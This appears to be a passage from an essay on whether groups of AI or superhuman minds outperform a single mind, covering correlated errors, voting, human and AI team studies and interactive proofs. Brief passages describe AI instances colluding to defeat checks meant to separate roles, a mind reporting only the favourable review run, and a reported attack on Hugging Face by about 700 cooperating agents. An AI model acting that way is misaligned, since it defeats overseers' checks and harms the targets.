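They also found that the result depends on the problem. When heights are completely random, doing well on one landscape doesn't predict doing well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar heights and a solver's skill carried over to new landscapes. Groups of the best solvers then did slightly better than random groups. When the range of step sizes was widened, the random groups did better again.

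Singer is an author of both papers. The 2019 paper warns against reading the Hong–Page result too broadly, while the 2026 essay uses it to support a general expectation that diverse groups will outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems. Other papers criticise the result more strongly. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) revises the assumptions to compare ability and diversity more fairly, and derives a theorem that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when.

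Even if the result held generally, the benefit would come from using many methods, which a single mind could do. The solvers in the simulation take turns, so one solver that used all nine methods in the same order would stop at the same points. A fast enough mind may not even need clever methods. As Thompson points out, the best way to solve Hong and Page's problem is to check all 2,000 points. The result matters for superhuman minds only when a problem is too large to search completely and different minds get stuck in different places. Minds with similar training may get stuck in the same place.

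### Correlated errors

Asking a second expert helps less if both experts tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one member's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 if both always make them together. Suppose N equally accurate members give their opinions. If v is the variance of one opinion, meaning how widely it tends to scatter, then the variance of the average is

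(v / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

If M members had independent errors, the variance of their average would be v/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

*Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of voting among models that interpret images, traces this formula to work by Kish in 1965. The formula is mathematically the same as Amdahl's law, with the correlation r in place of the serial share of the work. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r.

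| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A thousand minds whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent opinions. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth only about two, and adding 999,000 more minds has almost no effect. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would help much more.

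Measurements of current models are closer to the right-hand side of the table. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models acting as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, estimates from 30 models would be worth only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.7.

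These correlations do not necessarily mean that the models share false beliefs. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that differences in question difficulty are enough to make errors correlated. A group can still do well if its wrong answers vary. If 40% of members vote for the right answer and the other 60% split their votes evenly among twenty wrong ones, the right answer wins with 40% of the votes against 3% for each wrong answer.

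Voting works less well when members agree on the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote may have done worse partly because it gave weaker models the same weight as the best one. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so a group that could recognise right answers would have done much better than any of its members.

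Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, are more likely to give the same wrong answer. However, the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and other models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that more accurate models, when they are wrong, are more likely to give the same wrong answer. If this trend continued, superhuman minds in a group would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would be the same. That is a long extrapolation from multiple-choice tests. The trend may arise because better models rule out the obviously wrong options and choose the same plausible one, which may not happen on open-ended problems.

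Minds that rely on the same evidence could also make correlated errors, however capable they are. If no existing medical data recorded a rare side effect, a thousand different minds relying on that data might all miss it. They would need new evidence, such as results from a larger trial, which one mind could also run.

### Voting at every step

Checking can greatly improve the chance of success in long tasks. Suppose the plan for making the medicine has 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and any error ruins the plan. One mind working alone has a 0.99^1,000 chance of success, or about 0.004%.

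Now suppose three members do each step independently and go with the majority. To be cautious, assume that members who are wrong always agree on the same wrong answer. The majority then fails only if at least two members are wrong, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 74%, or about 99% with five members. Checking therefore makes an almost impossible task likely to succeed, if the members' errors are independent.

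Suppose instead that the members share some errors, because they all get certain steps wrong, and make the rest independently. Each member still has a 1% chance of error per step.

| Share of a member's errors common to all | Success with one member | Success with three | Limit with very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.004% | 29% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.004% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
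| All | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

In this example, the share of errors that members have in common is about equal to the correlation. With three members, even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the chance of success from 74% to 29%, and adding more members can't raise it above 37%.

More reliable members would need less checking. A superhuman mind that made an error only once in a million steps would complete the 1,000-step plan 99.9% of the time without checking, but it would still fail at a million-step project about 63% of the time. Whether superhuman minds benefit from checking therefore depends on both their error rate and the length of their projects.

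### Whether one mind can check itself

One mind could also do each step three times and go with the majority. If its errors are random slips, such as misreading a number, the attempts are independent and the result is the same as with three members. A mind running three times as fast could do this as quickly as the three members.

Voting among repeated answers from one model works in practice. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. It also cites evidence that the gain shrinks as a model becomes more accurate through training on its own output.

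But repeating a step doesn't remove an error that the mind makes every time. In the study of numerical estimates, a model's repeated answers to the same question varied almost independently around that model's own average. Averaging them removed the variation, but the average was often wrong. A mind that misunderstands how an impurity forms will probably misunderstand it again when it retries the step. Its copies would too, so a thousand of them are no better at removing this kind of error than one mind rechecking itself.

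*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested whether a model does better at competition mathematics when different attempts are given different instructions, such as to work backwards or to start with small cases. Varying the instructions did not improve the results, and using a more capable model mattered much more. The test covered only one kind of problem, but it is evidence against the idea that copies of one model given different instructions can replace models with different training.

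One mind can check itself in ways other than repetition. It can confirm a division by multiplying, run a proof through a checker or test a sample in the laboratory. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining whether the reasoning behind an answer is valid, instead of only counting how many agents gave it. These checks can expose a mistake that every member would have voted for, and one mind can carry them out as well as a group can.

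A second mind with different training is most useful where no test is available to check an answer, such as when judging whether a medicine will be harmless over thirty years. If one mind loaded a model with different training, this would count as consulting another mind under the weights test. The benefit of a second mind may be modest, since two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are only as useful as 1.3 independent ones.

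## How groups of people and of AI agents have performed against their best members

A second reviewer helps only if the group makes good use of both opinions, and real groups often don't. In experiments, how well a group seems to perform depends on whom it is compared with. Four people may beat a typical person but lose to the best of the four. Even if they beat their best member, they may lose to that person working alone for four times as long. Few studies of people include this equal-resources comparison.

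### Groups of people

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats human organisations as existing examples of intelligence beyond that of one person. It lists seven studies of group performance from 1924 to 2015, in which groups mostly did better than individuals.

In a 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw, groups of four solved logical and spatial puzzles much more often than individuals did. Some of this advantage needs no cooperation, because four people working separately also make four attempts. But Shaw also found that group members caught each other's mistakes. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

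In 1952, Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play Twenty Questions. Pairs and groups of four both did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better overall than pairs. Both did worse than individuals when compared on total working time. Individuals needed the fewest person-minutes per problem, and pairs needed fewer than groups of four.

Some other results depend on the task. In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them. A puzzle-maker has to fit every word to the words around it, so the work may be hard to divide. Averaging people's guesses, by contrast, requires no discussion. In a 1924 study, the average of many people's guesses about an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and larger groups did better.

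AI Impacts describes its survey as incomplete. Most of the studies it covers also compare groups with individuals of similar average ability, so they don't show that a group beats its best member.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which members know different facts and only the combined facts point to the right choice. In a review of 65 studies of such tasks, cited in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026), groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone had than on facts that only one member had. They were also far less likely to find the right choice than groups whose members all had the full information. A single person who knew all the facts would not have this problem.

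#### The dispute over collective intelligence

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that human groups have something like an IQ. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. It was more strongly related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

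Other psychologists dispute this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-examined the published data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did.

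Either way, the factor describes differences between groups, so it could exist even if every group did worse than its best member. The dispute matters more to someone deciding how to improve a group, because Bates and Gupta's result favours finding more capable members, while Woolley's favours better cooperation.

#### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team of thousands, who chose each move by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) mentions the game as an example of strong play by a group.

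The team, known as the World, played far better than most of its members could have alone, but its size may not be the reason. Several young experts recommended moves, and the voters usually followed Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American champion who drew on analysis from players in an online forum. Many participants also used chess programs. Nobody tested how well Krush would have done alone with the same programs and the same time for each move. In this game, thousands of weaker players with expert advice and computers still lost to one stronger player.

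### Teams of game engines

Game engines are the closest thing we have to a group of superhuman minds, although they are superhuman only at their games. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten versions of AlphaZero to play chess. One neural network played as all ten, with a label indicating which player it was. Nine players received a bonus for reaching positions that the others seldom reached, while the tenth was rewarded only for winning. Together, the ten played as many training games as the single AlphaZero they were compared with.

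They then played the team against an ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions. The results use the Elo scale, on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players score 50%, and a 50-point lead raises this to about 57%.

| Who played for the team | Score against AlphaZero | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Its best player in every game | 54.25% | 29.6 |
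| A player chosen for each opening by its record in other games | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| A player chosen for each opening with hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

A single player on the team accounted for more than half of the 50-point lead. Training alongside the others had exposed it to more varied games, but it needed no help from them during a match. Choosing a specialist for each opening added about 21 points. Only one member of the team played in each game, and both sides did the same amount of search for each move. However, the choice of specialist relied on the results of hundreds of other games from the same opening, and the single AlphaZero had no comparable way to use such records.

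The lead is small compared with what searching ahead adds. According to Zahavy and colleagues, AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it plays the network's first choice without searching, which gives it an expected score of only 0.3% against its usual self.

#### Puzzles that confuse a single engine

Diversity helped more with some chess puzzles that people can solve but engines find hard. Every player searched each position separately, so a larger team used more computing. To control for this, Zahavy and colleagues let the best player search several times with different random choices. The diverse team solved more puzzles than the best player did with repeated searches at each of the team sizes and search lengths they compared, so the gain came partly from differences between the players.

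The team had to submit one answer to each puzzle without seeing the solution. In the largest version of the experiment, it solved 9.16% more puzzles than its best player on a set of 200 that enthusiasts had collected to defeat chess engines. On the other four sets, it solved between 0.61% fewer and 1.67% more. It would have scored higher if it had always chosen a correct answer when one of its players had found one.

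Some players also solved positions devised by Roger Penrose that the ordinary AlphaZero could not solve. With a fixed amount of searching, this comes close to a difference in kind. But in a smaller version of the experiment, a single AlphaZero learned to solve such positions. It solved 3.64% of 53 puzzles at first, and 96.23% after practising from the same starting positions without seeing the solutions. The team did better because some of its members happened to gain useful experience in training. A single system could gain that experience too, if someone knew in advance which positions it should practise.

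Whether the team was a group is also debatable, because all ten players shared one set of weights. By that test they were one entity with ten styles of play. This supports the idea that one mind can contain useful differences in thinking, at least when its developers train it to.

On one large set of chess puzzles, diversity helped most when each player examined 625 lines of play, close to the 400 it examined in training. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that players may differ most at a medium level of skill, because beginners play badly in similar ways and near-perfect players have fewer good moves to choose from. They also suggest that the players may have learned to differ only under the conditions of their training. If the first explanation holds outside chess, a group of superhuman minds may gain less from diversity as its members approach the best possible answers.

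#### More processors or a faster one

Chess programs can also gain less from added processors than from an equal increase in one processor's speed. One processor running sixteen times faster would have searched sixteen times as fast, but the programmer Robert Hyatt reported in 1997 that his program Cray Blitz searched 11.1 times as fast on sixteen processors as on one. It searched 2.0 times as fast on two processors, 3.7 times on four and 6.6 times on eight.

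The loss arises because a chess program uses early results to skip moves that can't matter. A processor that starts on a move before those results arrive may do work that a single processor would have avoided. The loss was almost nothing with two processors and about 30% with sixteen. Still, sixteen processors were much better than one, and no one could buy a processor that was sixteen times faster.

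### Teams of AI agents

Current AI agents are general enough for researchers to test them on office work and research, but many tests give the team more computing than whatever it is compared with. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the system behind the research feature added to Claude in 2025. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 splits up a question and passes the parts to sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's own tests, this team did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

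The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and their number roughly indicates how much computing it uses. A single agent that searches the web also uses more tokens than a chat, so the team used less than 15 times as much computing as the single agent, but the test did not give them equal amounts. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a software company's summary, adds that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

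Much of the gain may therefore have come from extra computing. But a single agent might not have been able to use the same number of tokens equally well, because a model can keep only a limited amount of text in its context. Separate agents each have their own context, so using several can be a practical way to apply more computing to a question.

#### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, members worked separately and a final step merged their answers. In the second, a lead agent directed the rest. In the third, members debated as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with direct discussion between members.

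| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

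The changes are relative, so the best kind of team raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Financial analysis was easy to divide because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed operations. The Minecraft tasks were mostly short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, though only the crafting needed its own agent. Amdahl's law implies that a team gains little from such chains, but these teams did much worse than one agent because they used part of their budget on messages to coordinate.

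Teams whose members or lead agent checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams that merged separate answers without comparing them made 4.6% more.

It isn't clear whether the teams and single agents used equal amounts of computing. Kim and colleagues state that both had the same total number of reasoning tokens, but also that the teams' token budgets were 1.6 to 6.2 times as large. Those ratios match how many times more turns the teams took, so they may describe turns and not tokens. If the teams did have more tokens, the financial gains are partly due to extra computing, and the Minecraft losses are even stronger evidence against dividing such work.

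They also report that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This would matter a great deal for superhuman minds, which should succeed often. However, the best kind of team still helped with office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical evidence for the pattern is also weaker when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same set of tasks. Mixing models of different ability did not help with web research, where mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model.

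### Tests with equal computing

Several studies from 2026 match the computing used by single agents and teams more strictly, or at least give the single agent a better chance. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. Their questions required linking several facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, an agent must first identify the director. Single agents consistently matched or beat the teams.

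Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let C be everything in a single agent's context, M the messages that a team's members write after reading C, and Y the right answer. If I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

The data processing inequality implies that a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, and it may leave out useful facts. This gives an advantage to a single agent that uses its whole context perfectly. Real models can overlook facts in long texts, so a team whose members each read a short part may do better. The argument also doesn't apply when members collect evidence from different places, because the team then has information that the single agent lacks.

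*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that had separate roles, including a planner and an executor. Each side was allowed the same number of model calls to search for better instructions. The improved instructions raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 percentage points and the team's by 11.2, a difference well within the range of chance. In another version of the test, the team received two to three times as much computing as the single agent, and both succeeded 73.9% of the time. These results don't rule out a benefit from the team that was too small to detect.

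Older comparisons often gave the single agent only one attempt. *PACE* (2026) collected 318 comparisons from five studies that had tested each team against both one answer from a single model and a set of repeated answers. The team's margin was smaller against the repeated answers in 279 comparisons, including 53 in which the team beat the single answer but not the repeated ones. A researcher who tested only against one answer would have credited cooperation with much of the gain that repetition could achieve.

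Some results favour groups of agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared several methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In a "mixture of agents", several models answer a question and later layers of models combine their answers. This method was more accurate for the computing it used than voting among one model's repeated answers. Asking a model to revise its own answer did worse than a single attempt, despite using more computing. A mixture of agents can include models with different training, so the gain may come from differences between the models and not from their number alone.

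*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared 100 agents working separately, in one big team and in smaller teams side by side. The best result came from smaller teams. Returns diminished quickly when agents worked separately, with 20 agents achieving 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. As the number grew from 10 to 20, each extra agent improved the score by 1.27% when agents worked in teams and by 0.64% when they worked separately.

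The same experiment bears on whether many weaker minds can replace a more able one. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. For the same money, groups of them in teams of ten overtook agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the small model was priced at the cost of running the chips, and the larger one at what OpenAI charges for tokens, which need not equal OpenAI's costs. Equal money may therefore not mean equal computing. The tasks were also scored, so the group could keep its best attempt without having to work out which one was right.

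A group of agents can become less efficient as it grows. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. Larger groups used more tokens per agent and in total. These results measure token use, not the quality of the applications.

### Large groups and the rules they follow

A much larger group can do worse than one member if its members ignore one another. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with over two million accounts. They posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, and waited for agents to comment. On their own, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which many of these agents use, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions correctly. On MoltBook, only 0.19% of the questions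 received a correct comment, and 0.14% of the discussions reached the right answer as a whole.

The main reason was that 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, 8.6% of the discussions reached the right answer, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two models. Li and colleagues also showed these comments to nine models, after removing those that gave an answer outright. Three models then did better, five did worse and one did the same. One question out of 35 changes a score by almost 3 percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence.

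Easier tasks showed that the agents were more able than the totals suggest. Li and colleagues posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents ignored 93 of the posts, but 11 of their 12 attempts at the other 10 were correct. In another test, agents only had to read a number and post the next one in a sequence. They ignored 35 of 50 posts, and only 6 of their 17 comments on the other 15 continued the sequence correctly.

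The study did not hold the amount of computing equal, and most of the questions received almost none. MoltBook's agents also had no common goal and no reason to answer, so they were not a group in the sense used here. The experiment therefore shows that large numbers of agents do not automatically cooperate, but it gives little evidence about what two million agents could do if they were trying to solve the same problem.

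#### When rules beat a larger model

In Han's experiments, agents share a problem but need rules for using what they know. In one test, 16 cards each held a clue about which of 12 answers was right. Agents running a small model with 8 billion weights read the cards and recorded the clues. A program checked each record against the card and put it in a shared table, which a final agent used to answer. The rules also determined which cards each agent read. The final agent was right 26% of the time when three agents read two cards each, 96% when three read four each, and 100% when four read separate sets of four.

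The small model with these rules scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-weight model without them that could make the same number of calls. In another test, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Rules that traced each claim to a record let the small model beat the large one by 68 points, because repetition no longer counted as independent support.

Han held the number of calls equal, but not tokens or cost. The tests also created the problems that the rules were meant to solve. A single able mind with enough room to read all 16 cards might not need a table. In three other tests with more capable models, good rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, but gave no added benefit to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could do the same organising by itself. This suggests that some advantages of a well-run group disappear as its members become more able. Rules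 should still help where no member can see all the evidence.

#### Large projects without a control

The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how much AI agents can do in a real project. Porting a program means adapting or rewriting it for a different language or system, and this port took 11 days and used about 50 AI workflows.

No one gave a single agent the same job, so we can't tell from the project how much the number of workflows mattered. If all 50 ran throughout and the work divided perfectly, one workflow would have needed 550 days. If most of the 11 days went on steps that had to be done one after another, one workflow might have needed only a few more days. The outcome also depended on the model's ability, its tools and tests, and the decisions of the people in charge. To isolate the effect of number, researchers would have to repeat the project twice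 with a single agent that had the same model and tools, once with the same total computing and once with a fiftieth of it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had cooperated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that current agents can act together on a large scale, but not whether fewer agents could have carried out the same attack.

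### From current agents to superhuman members

The findings about the structure of tasks should apply best to superhuman minds. Work whose steps must be done in order can't be divided, however able the minds doing it are. The findings about the size of a team's losses may apply less well, because current agents mostly communicate by writing text, which uses tokens and leaves things out. If superhuman minds could share their internal states directly, they might lose much less by dividing a task.

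Tests with a fixed difficulty also tend to make groups of able members look unnecessary. Suppose a team fails half as often as a single agent. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time, the team succeeds 67.5% of the time. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the team succeeds 97.5% of the time, and an experiment with 20 questions would probably not detect the difference. Superhuman minds would presumably take on harder work, and one working alone might again fail often. So a team's advantage may shrink because the test is too easy, rather than because able minds gain less from working together.

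Few of these experiments were designed to detect a difference in kind. They mostly report average success rates, and a higher average may come entirely from tasks that a single agent sometimes solves too. Better evidence would be a task that a group solves but a single mind with the same amount of computing never solves. As with the physicists, a very small chance of success is hard to distinguish from none without many attempts. Even after 300 failures in a row, the single mind could still have about a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt.

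The Penrose chess positions come closest to showing that a group of superhuman minds can solve problems that one cannot, since the members were superhuman at chess and a single player failed within its search limit. Practice on the right positions removed that difference. In other fields, a mind may not know which experience it lacks, or may have no safe or quick way to practise. No experiment has yet tested whether, under those conditions, superhuman minds with different experience would solve problems that one such mind could not.

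## What takes several separate minds, and what coordination costs

The experiments with chess engines and AI agents compared groups with single agents on tasks that either could attempt. But some actions seem to need more than one party, such as confirming a claim independently, trading, filling roles that an institution keeps separate, and continuing after losing a member. One superhuman mind might manage these by running several isolated instances of itself. However, those instances may amount to separate minds, and separate minds have to spend effort coordinating.

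### Isolated instances of one mind

Suppose a superhuman mind concludes that an impurity in the medicine is harmless. It can start a second instance, give it the raw data without the conclusion, and see whether it reaches the same one. The second instance can't copy the first one's answer, but it may repeat a mistake that comes from their shared training. An outsider also has to worry that the mind, which controls both instances, could repeat the review ten times and report only the one time the second instance agreed. A regulator can prevent this by running the second instance on its own computers. By the severed-links test, the two instances are then separate minds, even though they have the same weights.

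Trade requires another owner, because a mind that owns both a solvent plant and a laboratory gains nothing by selling solvent to itself. It might have its instances bid for solvent in an internal market, but this would only help it decide how to use what it already has. It needs a trading partner when someone else owns the solvent, and that owner can be an ordinary human company. Bargaining also requires a partner who can refuse. An instance could play the supplier in a rehearsal, but its agreement would not deliver any solvent. An instance with its own property and aims would be a real second party that might refuse the deal.

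Institutions often divide roles so that no one can act unchecked. Many companies, for example, require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. A single mind could produce the paperwork for both roles through separate instances, but instances with a shared aim would not check each other, and neither would different minds with a shared aim. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the word "collusion" for cooperation between agents in settings where people wanted them to compete. An institution that can't tell who is behind its accounts might accept one mind as two signatories, but an institution that can tell should reject both the single mind and the united group. These roles require minds with different interests, so a group with a common goal has no clear advantage over one mind in filling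 them.

Hammond and colleagues list robustness among the reasons to use several agents, since others may succeed if one fails. If a data centre has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that three independent ones all fail in the same month is one in a million. A single mind can also recover from a failure. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can save an AI system's memory and code and restore both later. If restoring them takes an hour, the mind loses that hour and whatever it learned since the last backup, which hardly matters in a two-year trial. But in a chemical plant where a reaction could run out of control within a minute, a second instance has to be running already and receiving the same information. The pair would count as two by most of the tests, because either could carry on alone. If they are identical, though, a software fault or a malicious message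 could disable both at once.

### Interactive proofs

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a precise version of independent confirmation. In an interactive proof, a checker questions one or more provers who have unlimited computing power but may lie. The checker's time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length, such as its square or cube. Apart from a small chance of error, honest provers must be able to convince the checker of a true claim, and it must be impossible for any provers to convince it of a false one.

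*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-prover example that also works for molecules drawn as networks of atoms. Suppose the prover claims that two complicated diagrams show different networks, and the checker can't tell whether they do. The checker secretly picks one diagram, redraws it with the atoms in a random order, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always work out the answer. If they are the same, the new drawing could have come from either diagram, so even an all-powerful prover is right only half the time. A false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

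The set of claims that provers can establish in this way depends on how many there are and what they share.

| Whom the checker questions | Class of problems | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | Yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's length, however long it takes |
| Two provers who cannot communicate | NEXP | Problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof itself may be exponentially long |
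| Two provers who cannot communicate but share quantum entanglement | RE | Problems where a program will eventually confirm every "yes", but may run forever if the answer is "no" |

A typical PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. For an example of a NEXP problem, suppose a short formula describes a network of 2^100 (about 10^30) points. The problem is to decide whether every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two connected points match. The proof is a list of about 10^30 colours, which no checker could read.

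#### Why a second prover helps

Ji and colleagues use a smaller problem to explain what a second prover adds. To continue the medicine example, suppose a factory stores thousands of chemicals in two buildings and wants to put chemicals that react dangerously with each other in different buildings. Each chemical reacts dangerously with the same number of others. Two provers claim to know an arrangement that separates at least 90% of the dangerous pairs, and the checker knows that if they are wrong, no arrangement separates more than 60%.

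The checker picks a dangerous pair at random, then asks each prover about one chemical from it, chosen separately at random. If both provers get the same chemical, which happens half the time, they must name the same building; otherwise they must name different buildings. If a good arrangement exists, honest provers pass at least 95% of the time. If none exists, no pair of isolated provers can pass more than 90% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the difference between about 950 passes and at most about 900 is enough to tell the two cases apart.

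A single prover that heard both questions could pass every round without having an arrangement. It would name the same building when the chemicals were the same and different buildings when they weren't. Two isolated provers can't do this, because neither knows what the checker asked the other. To be consistent, each needs an answer ready for every chemical, and those answers together form an arrangement.

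Extending this to all of NEXP is harder, because a random question would almost never test the one bad connection among 10^30 points. The 1991 proof by Babai, Fortnow and Lund solves this problem by making the provers encode their answer so that a single flaw shows up in much of the encoding.

Each prover has unlimited computing power and could find the arrangement, or the 10^30 colours, alone. Adding a second prover doesn't increase what they can compute, but it lets them prove more to a checker that has no reason to trust either of them than a lone prover could.

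#### What entanglement adds

Entanglement is a link between particles. It can't carry messages, but it can make measurements on the particles agree more closely than any plan made in advance could. In a simple game, each of two isolated players receives a 0 or a 1 at random and answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case the answers must differ. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, and about 85% of the time with it.

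Ji and colleagues note that entanglement could hurt the checker by giving dishonest provers new ways to coordinate, or help by allowing the checker to set tasks that only entangled provers can do. They proved that, overall, entanglement greatly expands what the checker can verify. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains that two isolated provers who share entanglement can convince a checker that a given program will eventually stop, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. The questioning takes a limited time, however long the program runs. The provers can't in general prove that a program will run forever.

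NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is much larger, but no one has proved it. So it is possible, though unlikely, that two ordinary provers have no advantage over one. Two provers that share entanglement certainly have an advantage, because RE includes problems that no algorithm can solve, PSPACE does not, and quantum abilities do not take a lone prover beyond PSPACE. This is perhaps the clearest proven case of two minds doing something that one can't, however able the one is.

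The theorem also assumes ideal provers. Real superhuman minds could prove only what they had worked out, and they would need quantum equipment to share entanglement. Someone would also have to state the claim mathematically. A pair of minds might convince a regulator that a huge calculation about the medicine is correct, but the regulator couldn't tell from questioning them whether the data behind it are complete.

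#### One mind as both provers

One mind could supply both provers by running two instances, if the checker could be sure that they were not communicating. The instances can have the same weights and agree on a strategy beforehand, because the test is designed for provers that may be conspiring. By contrast, shared training weakens a regulator's second opinion.

The checker could use distance to keep the provers from communicating. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres, so if provers that far apart answer in less time, neither answer can depend on the other's question. Even a mind that spans the planet would have to answer as two separate parts within that time.

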